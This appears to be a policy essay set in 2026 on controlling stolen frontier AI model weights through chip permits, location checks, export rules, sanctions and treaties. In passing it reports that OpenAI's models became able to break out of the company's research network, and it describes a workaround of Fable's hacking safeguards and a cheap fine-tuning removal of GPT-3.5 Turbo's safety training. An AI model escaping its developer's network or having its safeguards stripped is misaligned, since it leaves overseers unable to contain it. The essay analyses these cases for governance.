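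Even a perfect permit system would have trouble with stolen weights, because a permit covers a chip regardless of whose model it runs. If the criminal group rents chips from a cloud company with valid permits, the stolen model runs normally. Permits would mainly help against smuggled or stolen chips, and against a cloud company that ignored its other duties. How well they worked in those cases would depend on how far the operator would go to tamper with its chips. A public company would rarely risk being caught tampering. A foreign company might try it secretly, and a foreign state could do it openly with a well-equipped laboratory.

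### Location checks and the bills in Congress

Congress has considered a milder change to chips in the Chip Security Act, which would require sellers to make sure that advanced chips can be located. The 2025 version quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* gives the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to impose the requirement. Exporters would also have to report violations such as disabled tracking.

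One way to locate a chip is to measure how long it takes to reply to a server in a known place. The chip signs its reply with its private key. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Using several servers can narrow down the area. An operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but officials could treat an unexplained delay as suspicious. A better way to cheat is to extract the chip's private key and put it on another chip in an approved location.

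*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based location checks on Nvidia's H100, the chip before the H200. That makes location checks much closer to ready than permits. But these checks only detect chips that have moved to the wrong country, so they would miss a stolen model running on a lawfully owned server in Ohio.

The Act would not create chip permits. *The Chip Security Act* by CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill must not be read as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism." That clause probably helped the bill, since Nvidia has campaigned against kill switches and back doors.

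The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on March 26, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links the new urgency to an indictment the week before that accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that the bill would be added to the Senate's version of the annual defense bill. On December 3, Congress was still considering stricter chip controls for the defense bill, according to the Washington Sun.

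Two other bills concern cloud services and smuggling. The Remote Access Security Act, meant to stop companies from renting chips that they are not allowed to buy, passed the House by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still described it as on the way on December 4. In May the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would set up a whistleblower program (NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program* (2026)). The program may also be useful against weight thieves, because a technician who installs a rack for a strange customer knows things that no meter or tracking chip records.

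### The rule of November 19, 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips could often rent them in another country. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this to a 2009 opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014, that export rules don't cover providing computing power through the cloud. In August, Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that a US agency had begun mapping these rentals after Moonshot published Kimi K3. BIS (2026) says its new rule should keep companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the restrictions.

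The rule requires chip suppliers to get a license if they know that a data center outside the United States will use the chips to provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This includes companies whose parent is based in one of those places.

A "large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's units are its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 has about 990 × 16, or 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H200s, or roughly 200 of the faster B300s. That is less than a hundredth of the cluster threshold in Biden's order. Under the assumptions in the table above, a company serving a million people would exceed it. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 total about a twelfth of the threshold.

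Splitting chips between sites doesn't necessarily keep a customer under the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites networked so that they can share work as one. The rule also covers a data center that buys chips for other purposes and later takes on a Chinese customer, even if whoever has the chips took no part in the original sale. Most of the licensing bills don't reach later holders of weights in this way, since their duties stay with the developer when a copy passes to someone else.

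Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. BIS also maintains that some earlier arrangements already needed one. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, BIS had told exporters that chips meant for companies based in China required a license. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims in the new rule about past deployments contestable.

Suppliers now also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Shipments for US-based companies are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The reports should give officials a better idea of where the chips are. The same rule withdraws the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced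 export control on model weights.

The rule has gaps that a holder of stolen weights could use. It exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, so somebody has to check that a customer who claims this exemption is really running such a system. The rule may not stop a front company in Singapore with hidden Chinese owners if the supplier has no reason to suspect it. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers inside the United States and use them from abroad.

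More fundamentally, whether the rule applies depends on where a customer is based and how much computing it uses, not on whether its model is stolen. The rule covers a Chinese company running its own model on 800 H200s but probably not one running Tarn's stolen model on 60, unless other Chinese customers at the same data center bring the total over the threshold.

### Which holders each tool could catch

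| Tool | Domestic insider or firm | Criminal group | Foreign company | Foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on large clusters | Only a firm running the model on a huge scale | No | Only if its own country has the same duty | No |
| Data-center licenses | A firm with a large facility, but not an engineer with one server | Unlikely | Possibly, if it uses a licensed site abroad | No |
| Know-your-customer rules | Yes, if the person rents under a real name | Sometimes, if the group is careless | Yes, if investigators can trace who owns it | Only through a front company they can expose |
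| Chip permits | Little more than identity checks would | If it uses stolen chips | If it uses smuggled chips and can't disable the meter | Probably not |
| Location checks | No | Only if its chips turn up in a forbidden place | If it uses smuggled chips | It may show that chips are missing, but not what they run |
| November 2026 rule | No | Very unlikely | Yes, above about 760 H200s rented outside the US | Only through companies that rent for it |

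In most of these cases, "catch" means an official gets a name or address to investigate. Only a permit could stop the model from running, and it could do so only by stopping the chip.

Know-your-customer rules seem the best of the six for finding thieves. They are the only ones that work when a thief uses just a few dozen chips, and the government could introduce them without waiting for new hardware. They work best against the engineer, who is also the easiest to prosecute. The November rule is the most useful against foreign companies, but it was written to slow Chinese AI development and would catch a company with stolen weights mostly by accident.

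### Privacy, lawful users and the chips already sold

A know-your-customer rule would require cloud providers to collect identity documents from a large number of people to find a few thieves, and criminals could steal those records. A journalist or dissident may have good reasons to rent computers without giving a name. Applying the rule only to customers who rent at least eight large-memory chips for more than a few days would exempt most individuals. It would still cover many start-ups, which seems acceptable if the provider keeps the records and hands them over only on a court order.

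Chip permits raise a bigger problem, because whoever issues them can shut down a company's business. O'Gara and colleagues warn that this power could invite government overreach, and that information leaving the chips could expose trade secrets. They cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to listen to calls. Privacy objections and weaknesses in the technology kept it from wide use. A permit system that reported only the work a chip had done would be less intrusive, but customers would have to trust that it reported nothing else.

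The November rule is already making it harder for lawful users to get computing power. Chip sellers have told specialized cloud companies that they won't supply them if any of their capacity goes to Chinese firms, according to CNBC reporting summarized by Stan (2026) in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. The rule allows up to 12 million units, but refusing every such customer is safer for a seller than counting. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and that banks have paused lending to related projects. These restrictions can delay servers for buyers with no connection to stolen weights, such as a Malaysian hospital.

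Chips already sold limit what any new rule can do. Nanos and colleagues, of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. They rely partly on private data. Their public evidence is that China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping there, though they acknowledge that this includes ordinary servers and that the two governments count differently. Even if the true figure were a third of their estimate, 0.5 gigawatts, and each chip drew 2 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, China would have 250,000 of these chips, enough for nearly 4,000 setups of the size Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3.

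Smuggled chips have become expensive. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s. That price hurts a company that needs thousands of racks to train a model, but someone who has stolen a model and needs only one rack to run it still saves hundreds of millions of dollars.

Permits and built-in location checks would come with new chips, but manufacturers are still selling chips without them. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip lasts about three years, so the old ones should gradually leave the big data centers. This turnover helps less against theft, because a thief only has to run the model and can do that on the old chips that developers sell when they upgrade to keep up with competitors.

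## Export controls and holders in other countries

Many of those older chips are already abroad, along with the holders who are hardest to reach. Governments usually keep technology from foreigners through export controls, which are a form of licensing. An American company that wants to send a listed item to another country applies to BIS for permission, naming the recipient and the intended use. The law also treats some transfers within the country as exports. For example, letting a foreign employee in California see controlled technology is a "deemed export" to that employee's country.

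The exporter has to apply for permission, so Tarn would need to apply if it wanted to keep a copy of a controlled model on a server in Singapore. An engineer who uploads a stolen copy to the same server is also an exporter, and a willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for trade-secret theft. Prosecutors wouldn't have to show that anyone stood to gain. But the engineer won't apply, so officials have no chance to refuse permission. Against a thief, export control mostly gives prosecutors another charge to bring after an arrest.

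### The rule of January 2025

In its final week, the Biden administration added model weights to the export control list for the first time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created an entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Sending such weights anywhere in the world required a license, which officials would normally refuse. The bureau justified this strictness by arguing that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of everything the model can do, and that weights are so easy to copy that it would be difficult to stop them from spreading further.

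Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, got easier terms. A company based in one of them could receive the weights without a license, even at a site in a third country, unless that country was China or another place under a US arms embargo. The exporter first had to make sure the recipient had taken specified security measures. BIS gave companies until January 2026 to comply with those measures, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule.

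Developers could still publish weights without a license. They could also export a closed model without one if it was weaker than the best published model, since a hostile government would have no reason to divert it. If this exemption had still applied in July 2026, and officials had judged Kimi K3 the best published model, its release would have exempted every closed American model trained with less computing than it takes to match K3. People who adapted a published model were exempt if they added no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the computing needed to match the best published model, whichever was greater. Foreign customers could still use American models through an API.

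The rule even covered weights that a foreign company trained in its own country, if it used chips subject to American export controls. At the time, nearly everyone who could train a model that large used such chips.

BIS warned that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously." The rule could help prevent theft by keeping lawful copies out of badly protected buildings. For instance, Tarn couldn't simply have delivered its model to a bank in a country not on the list. But the rule did little about a copy stolen from Tarn's own servers in California. It also exempted the foreign staff of American companies, so it didn't limit who inside Tarn could read the weights.

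The security measures never took effect. In May 2025, around the time companies had to start complying with the rest of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* quotes the department's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation." The entry stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until the chip rule of November 2026 withdrew it.

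### June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so capable at hacking that the company held it back from wide release. According to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), the White House prepared an executive order on such models, invited AI executives to the signing, and then abruptly postponed it in late May. President Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2.

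Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models," based on classified tests of their hacking ability. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. A developer that joined would let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it, and would choose those partners with officials. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

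A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards against its use for hacking. It isn't clear what the government thought of the release beforehand. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But 9to5Mac relays an Axios report that the administration had earlier tried and failed to stop a release, apparently that of Mythos.

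At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, as quoted in News Times (2026), said the company "must submit an application" for a license before exporting or transferring either model to any country or any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply, and that hundreds of millions of people were using the recalled model.

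*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time Anthropic had to comply at roughly 90 minutes. The shutdown took longer. Willison (2026), a programmer, was running a script that sent Fable a greeting every minute, and it stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

### The legal basis and the objections

Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company privately that it needs a license for something the published rules don't clearly cover. According to Just Security, the department has regularly sent these letters to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but had never sent one this broad.

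The letter relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking ability gives that concern some factual basis, but doubts that a provision about named countries can support a worldwide license requirement.

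A bigger doubt is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Its customers use the models through an API, so the weights don't move. Under the BIS opinions that had left cloud computing uncontrolled, this remote use wasn't an export either. Congress was also still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had power over remote access.

Anthropic objected to the evidence. It understood that the government had learned of one way around Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic said this turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order thrown out.

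In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked what standard the department had applied and whether it had tested other companies' models against it. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires for controls on emerging technologies. One of the four, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month.

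### How the controls ended

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily. On June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, as well as the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, so that American organizations defending critical infrastructure could use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's statement that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases."

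Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also said it would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release (Fortune, 2026).

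No one has reported that OpenAI received such a letter, but on June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman posted that the company had planned an open launch and had limited it at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, gave the administration's account to a House committee on July 14. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied that a phone call from another company had prompted the order, and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He confirmed that there had been no interagency review and argued that an "is informed" letter doesn't need one. Asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he said that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict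 the models of any developer that bypasses the process in the June order, and that the industry has now seen this. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he also described the episode as a step toward objective standards for the whole government.

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it.

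### A license in all but name

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though none would alone. The government decides what standard a model must meet, which organizations get it early and when the public can have it. Companies can decline to take part, but they have all seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center worries that an administration could secretly favor a political ally or a company in which the president's family has invested. It accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos.

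Kessler's answer about "tools at our disposal" supports the argument, since he was explaining why a developer would volunteer. Legally, though, only Anthropic was told to get a license, and only for those 18 days. OpenAI would have broken no known rule by launching GPT-5.6 on schedule. The practical effect was still close to that of a deployment license, and in some ways worse for the companies than a real one. They have no published standard to meet and no deadline for an answer. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, Anthropic could have demanded a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order.

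The Center wants Congress to write such a law, with public disclosure, review by the courts and a temporary power to restrict models. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic similarly said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear and fair process set out in statute.

Whatever its legal merits, the order worked on Anthropic because the company has a known address and chief executive, can switch off its servers, and had a lot to lose, including a planned stock market listing. The government couldn't have sent the letter to someone it didn't know about. If a criminal group had stolen Mythos 5 in May, the order would have taken the model away on the evening of June 12 from the banks and hospitals that were using it to find their own weaknesses, while the group kept using its copy.

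The 2025 rule covered the weights file but not API access, whereas the 2026 letter targeted access to the models. The US has had no standing entry for frontier model weights on its control list since November 2026, although it has shown that it can take such a model offline in an evening.

### A foreign company that does business in America

Suppose the thieves sell Tarn's weights to a software company abroad that has American customers. Tarn can sue the company and prosecutors can charge it, and American courts have some power over it because it wants to keep its contracts, bank accounts and perhaps an office in the United States.

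In 2011, Sinovel, a Chinese maker of wind turbines, paid an engineer in Austria to copy control software belonging to an American supplier, AMSC. Sinovel put the software in its turbines, including some it had sold to customers in Massachusetts, where investigators could examine them. An American jury convicted Sinovel in 2018, seven years later, which would be several generations of AI models. The court fined it $1.5 million, the maximum, and Sinovel agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million, about a tenth of the more than $550 million in losses that the court found.

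A market ban might be quicker. The US International Trade Commission can keep out goods that a company made with stolen trade secrets, even if the theft happened abroad. It banned railway wheels from China on those grounds, and an appeals court upheld the ban in 2011. But in 2015 the same court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* that the commission's power covers physical articles, not data sent over the internet. The commission could therefore probably block imports of a robot with Tarn's model inside it, but not a chatbot running on a server in another country.

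Sanctions avoid this difficulty. They can freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it, so its American customers, banks and cloud providers would have to drop it. A law that President Biden signed in January 2023 requires sanctions on foreign companies that knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant thefts of American trade secrets that threaten national security or the economy. It could therefore cover a company that knowingly bought stolen weights but had nothing to do with the break-in. Officials also don't have to convince a jury. Sanctions are probably the strongest threat available against a company that depends on American customers.

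### A foreign company with no American business

A foreign company that sells only in its own country can ignore an American court order. Sanctions still hurt it somewhat, because many foreign banks would rather lose one customer than risk their access to dollars, but they may have little effect if a domestic bank is willing to keep serving the company. In October 2026, the US sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Linwei Ding.

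The other usual tool is the Entity List, a trade blacklist kept by BIS. Suppliers need a license to send American goods or technology to a company on the list, and BIS often refuses to grant one. In October 2018, BIS listed Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese chipmaker that US prosecutors then accused of using designs stolen from the American company Micron. Jinhua's new factory depended on American machines and on engineers to maintain them. The engineers left, and Jinhua's plans for mass production stalled.

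A judge acquitted Jinhua for lack of proof in 2024, years after the government blacklisted it. Blacklisting can therefore stop a company long before a court decides whether it did anything wrong. This is convenient for the government, but a mistake could stop an innocent company.

The method would work less well for weights. A chip factory constantly needs parts and service, but a company running Tarn's model needs only a few dozen chips, which it may already own. Blacklisting the company would mainly stop it from growing. BIS was also barely using the list. By July 2026 it had added nobody since October 2025, its longest gap since 2008, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, cited by S&P Global. At the July hearing, Kessler called his own enforcement unit overburdened, according to Legis1.

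The effect of criminal charges against the company's managers depends on where they travel. China generally doesn't extradite its citizens, and Russia's constitution forbids it. An executive charged with buying stolen weights would be safe at home but would risk arrest on a holiday in Italy. The charges would limit the executive's travel, but they wouldn't stop the company from running the model.

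### A foreign state

The United States has been charging foreign government hackers since 2014. The table covers seven of the best-known cases.

| Year | Accused | Main target | Charged | Brought before a US court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Chinese army officers | US metal, nuclear and solar companies | 5 | 0 |
| 2017 | Two Russian intelligence officers and two hired hackers | Yahoo accounts | 4 | 1 |
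| 2018 | Russian military intelligence officers | Democratic Party and election offices | 12 | 0 |
| 2020 | Chinese army officers | Equifax, a credit agency | 4 | 0 |
| 2020 | Russian military intelligence officers | Ukraine's power grid, and companies worldwide | 6 | 0 |
| 2024 | Hackers tied to Chinese state security | Politicians, officials and companies | 7 | 0 |
| 2025 | Staff of a Chinese hacking contractor and two police officers | Dissidents, media and governments | 10 | 0 |

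That makes 47 people, since one Russian officer appears twice. One of them, Karim Baratov, a hired hacker living in Canada, pleaded guilty in a US court and was sentenced to five years in prison. None of the other 46, including all the serving officers, is publicly known to have stood trial in the US.

The US has had more success catching suspects who leave their own country. Belgian police arrested Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer trying to steal jet-engine secrets, when he traveled there in 2018 to meet a supposed source. Belgium extradited him, an Ohio jury convicted him in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years. He returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024. In July 2025, Italian police arrested Xu Zewei at a Milan airport on a US warrant for allegedly stealing Covid-19 research for Chinese state security.

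Indictments also tell companies how a group works and give officials a basis for sanctions. They may have helped persuade President Xi Jinping to agree, in September 2015, that neither the Chinese nor the American government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The agreement came a year after the first indictment, while the Obama administration was threatening sanctions. The security firm FireEye later reported a sharp fall in Chinese break-ins, although the fall had begun before the agreement, and China was reorganizing its army at the same time. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

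None of these measures forces a state to give up stolen weights. A government that has stolen Tarn's weights can store them in a military data center and pay its hackers in its own currency. Cutting it off from new chips would limit how many copies it could run. Its hackers and their superiors might be unable to travel abroad and might lose any money they keep there, but a government that wanted the weights badly enough to steal them would surely accept that.

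### What an agreement would have to contain

Unless forced, a state will give up a stolen model only if it agrees to. The 2015 promise is a starting point for such an agreement, but it covered only theft meant to help companies, so a government that stole weights for its army or spies would not have broken it. It also covered only the act of stealing, so it imposed no duty on a state that had bought its copy from criminals.

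A useful agreement would have to forbid states from keeping or using another country's unreleased weights, however they got them, and from passing copies to allies or contractors. It would also have to cover models made by fine-tuning or distilling the stolen model, or a state could evade the ban with a few days of extra training. Since few governments will confess to theft, the agreement would probably need a period in which states could delete their copies without admitting anything.

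Checking for copies would be the hardest part. Inspectors could identify an exact copy by its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, but changing a single weight changes the code. To find altered copies, they would have to compare the weights statistically, which works because a fine-tuned copy stays close to the original. The comparison would also have to allow for a careful cheat reordering the model's internal units, which moves the weights around without changing the model's answers. Neither government would show its weights to the other, so the checks would have to run on a sealed machine that both sides trusted and that reported only whether the weights matched.

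Even then, inspectors could test only what they were shown. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed. International investigators later found that its government had used sarin again in 2017. Weights are easier to hide than nerve agent, which requires tanks and trained people, because they can be kept in a drawer. Limiting large-scale use would be a more realistic goal for an agreement. Running 1.25 million agents takes about 100,000 chips, and inspectors with access to every data center of that size could check what was running there. A state would presumably allow this only if it got something in return, such as the same access to American data centers.

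By early December 2026, no public agreement required a state to declare, delete or stop using a stolen model. These come closest:

| Agreement | What governments accepted | Why it doesn't bind a state holding stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| US and China, 2015 | No hacking to steal trade secrets for their companies | Leaves out military and intelligence purposes; no inspections |
| G20 leaders' statement, 2015 | Much the same, among the largest economies | The same limits, and not legally binding |
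| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU would cooperate on the risks of frontier AI | No specific duties |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | AI must respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | States need not apply it to national security activities |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime, 2024 | Members make hacking a crime and help each other investigate it | Aimed at individual criminals, not at governments that hack |

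The smallest useful step would be to extend the 2015 promise to model weights stolen for any purpose. The United States would then have to make the same promise about Chinese models, and its intelligence agencies would probably object.

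## What licensing achieves if some copies are stolen

Suppose Congress passes a licensing law and an AI developer obeys it, but a foreign government steals the developer's model anyway. The developer must still accept inspections, audits and a release date that officials can postpone, while the foreign government can use the same model without these restrictions. Critics have long argued that such a law restrains only the companies careful enough to follow it. They also expect it to protect the largest developers from competition and to concentrate the most valuable models in a few places known to thieves.

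### The argument that licensing only slows the careful

The best-known version of this case is *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They point out that malicious actors can ignore the licensing requirement and train models anyway. A government could watch data centers for large training runs, but a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper to train, so officials would have to watch more computers in more countries over time.

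They cite a 44-fold fall between 2012 and 2019 in the price of training an image-recognition system to the same accuracy. They also estimate that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, cost less than $1 million to train on 384 chips over 60 days. That is about 553,000 chip-hours, so the estimate holds at the lowest rental price they quote, $1.44 an hour, but at the highest, $4.10, training would cost $2.3 million. A great many organizations could afford either sum. They conclude that licensing would work for a few years at most, until too many people could afford to train such models for anyone to police them.

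A 44-fold fall in seven years means the cost halves about every 15 months. At that rate, a training run that costs $300 million now would cost $10 million in a little over six years. The cost of training language models has probably fallen faster than that, so "a few years" looks about right.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that if only a handful of licensed companies can build advanced models, thousands of apps will depend on the same few models, and an attacker who finds one flaw can use it everywhere. Those companies would have great influence over what people may say to a chatbot and what it says back. They could also dismiss critics of AI policy as outsiders who lack expertise. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have academics, companies and nonprofits all building and testing advanced models.

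Compliance costs also favor large companies. A license that costs $20 million a year (an invented figure) would take 0.2 percent of a $10 billion budget but 20 percent of a $100 million one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has complained that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a "DMV for AI," a reference to the state offices that issue driver's licenses. Kahn (2026), who covered the remark for Fortune, answers that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Exempting small developers removes most of this burden, although it gives a company just below the threshold a reason to stay below it.

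A delay of a few years may be more valuable than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. In the three and a half years between Sam Altman's testimony on licensing and December 2026, OpenAI's models became able to break out of the company's research network on their own. A delay of that length gives banks, hospitals and software companies time to prepare for what the next models can do.

The critics' argument about enforcement applies to people who train their own models, which thieves don't do. Every stolen frontier model was first trained by a firm that regulators can easily find. In both leaks that RAND counted, Meta's and Mistral's, the firm itself had given out the copies that leaked. A rule that binds the firm can therefore govern how it handles the weights before anyone takes them, when the rule can still make a difference. This reply doesn't cover a foreign rival that trains its own model, and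 the critics are right on that point.

### Whether restrictions push the risk out of sight

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting models can make the danger worse. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, some people will turn to informal copies, some will become more dependent on foreign cloud companies, and others will switch to providers outside Western rules. In each case, officials would see less than they did before.

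Most countries can't train advanced models. Only 39 host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the chips needed for training. For the rest, adapting a published model is one of the few ways to have a system that a foreign company can't switch off.

As evidence of displacement, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The research firm Gartner surveyed 302 security managers, and 69 percent knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organization had banned.

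This evidence shows that people get around restrictions, but not that restrictions backfire. Nobody knows how many more chips would have reached China without export rules. The employees in the survey were breaking office policy, probably with ordinary chatbots, so their behavior is weak evidence of who would run a stolen frontier model. Gomes also accepts that licensing and export controls can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities. The paper is a better argument against broad bans on open models than against a license for the few companies at the frontier.

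Gomes cites experiments from 2024 that weaken one assumption behind licensing, that a model is safe as long as its weights stay with the developer. Researchers removed the safety training from GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's customer interface, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. OpenAI can close the account of a customer who does this, but nobody can cut off access for someone who holds the weights.

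Gomes would put the controls in the chips instead. The chips would log large training runs, report regularly to an authority that several governments share, and run a frontier model only if they were in a machine approved for it. The last rule would matter most for theft, because chips that enforced it would not run a stolen copy.

But the prototypes are a long way from doing this. One moved a protected program between machines in 0.7 seconds, with at most 16 kilobytes of data. Tarn's model is about 60 million times larger than that. Most such systems also protect only a computer's ordinary processor, and language models ran on average twelve times faster on AI chips than on ordinary processors in one set of tests.

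### The disagreement in numbers

A small model shows where the two sides part. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers in arbitrary units of harm:

H = L(1 − e) + pS

H is the expected harm from one frontier model. L is the harm that would come from the developer's own use and release of it, and e is the share of that harm that licensing prevents. The chance that somebody steals the weights is p, and S is the harm if they do. Let L be 60 and S be 100.

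| Case | e | p | Harm through the developer | Expected harm through theft | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licensing | 0 | 0.4 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Licensing, theft equally likely | 0.5 | 0.4 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Licensing that also halves the chance of theft | 0.5 | 0.2 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Licensing that makes theft much likelier | 0.5 | 0.7 | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Licensing removes 30 units of harm even if it does nothing to stop thieves. Critics are right that it leaves the other 40 units in place, but the reduction still has value. It would disappear only if licensing itself raised the chance of theft from 0.4 to 0.7.

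More generally, licensing lowers H as long as it raises p by less than eL/S, which here is 0.3. That margin depends heavily on the inputs. If a theft would do 600 units of harm instead of 100, the margin shrinks to 0.05, and a rise in p from 0.40 to 0.45 cancels the benefit of licensing. If S is 100 but inspectors prevent only a tenth of the harm the developer would do, the margin is 0.06. So someone who thinks that inspections achieve little, or that theft is much the greater danger, should want a license only if it comes with strong security.

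Accounting for foreign rivals requires another term, R, for the harm from models that other people build without a license. If R is 200, licensing without better security reduces total harm from 300 to 270, a cut of 10 percent instead of the 30 percent calculated without R. Gomes's displacement would raise R. If customers who can't get Tarn's model move to an unsupervised one and this adds 30 units of harm, the benefit of licensing is gone, even though nobody stole anything.

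### What could move the chance of theft

A license could make theft easier by giving inspectors access to the weights. Amodei wants evaluators inside AI companies to have much the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. If 200 people at Tarn can reach the weights and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 18 percent. Twenty evaluators with the same access would raise it to just under 20 percent. That is a real increase in risk, but far less than the 30 points that would cancel the gain, and most evaluators could do their work without being able to copy the file. The copy of the weights that officials could request under the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill is a bigger worry.

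Licensing also delays release. While officials review an application, the finished model sits on Tarn's servers, where it could be stolen before any customer can use it. The delay raises S, because a model is worth more to a thief before its release. It may not raise p much over the model's whole life, since the weights will be on more servers after release.

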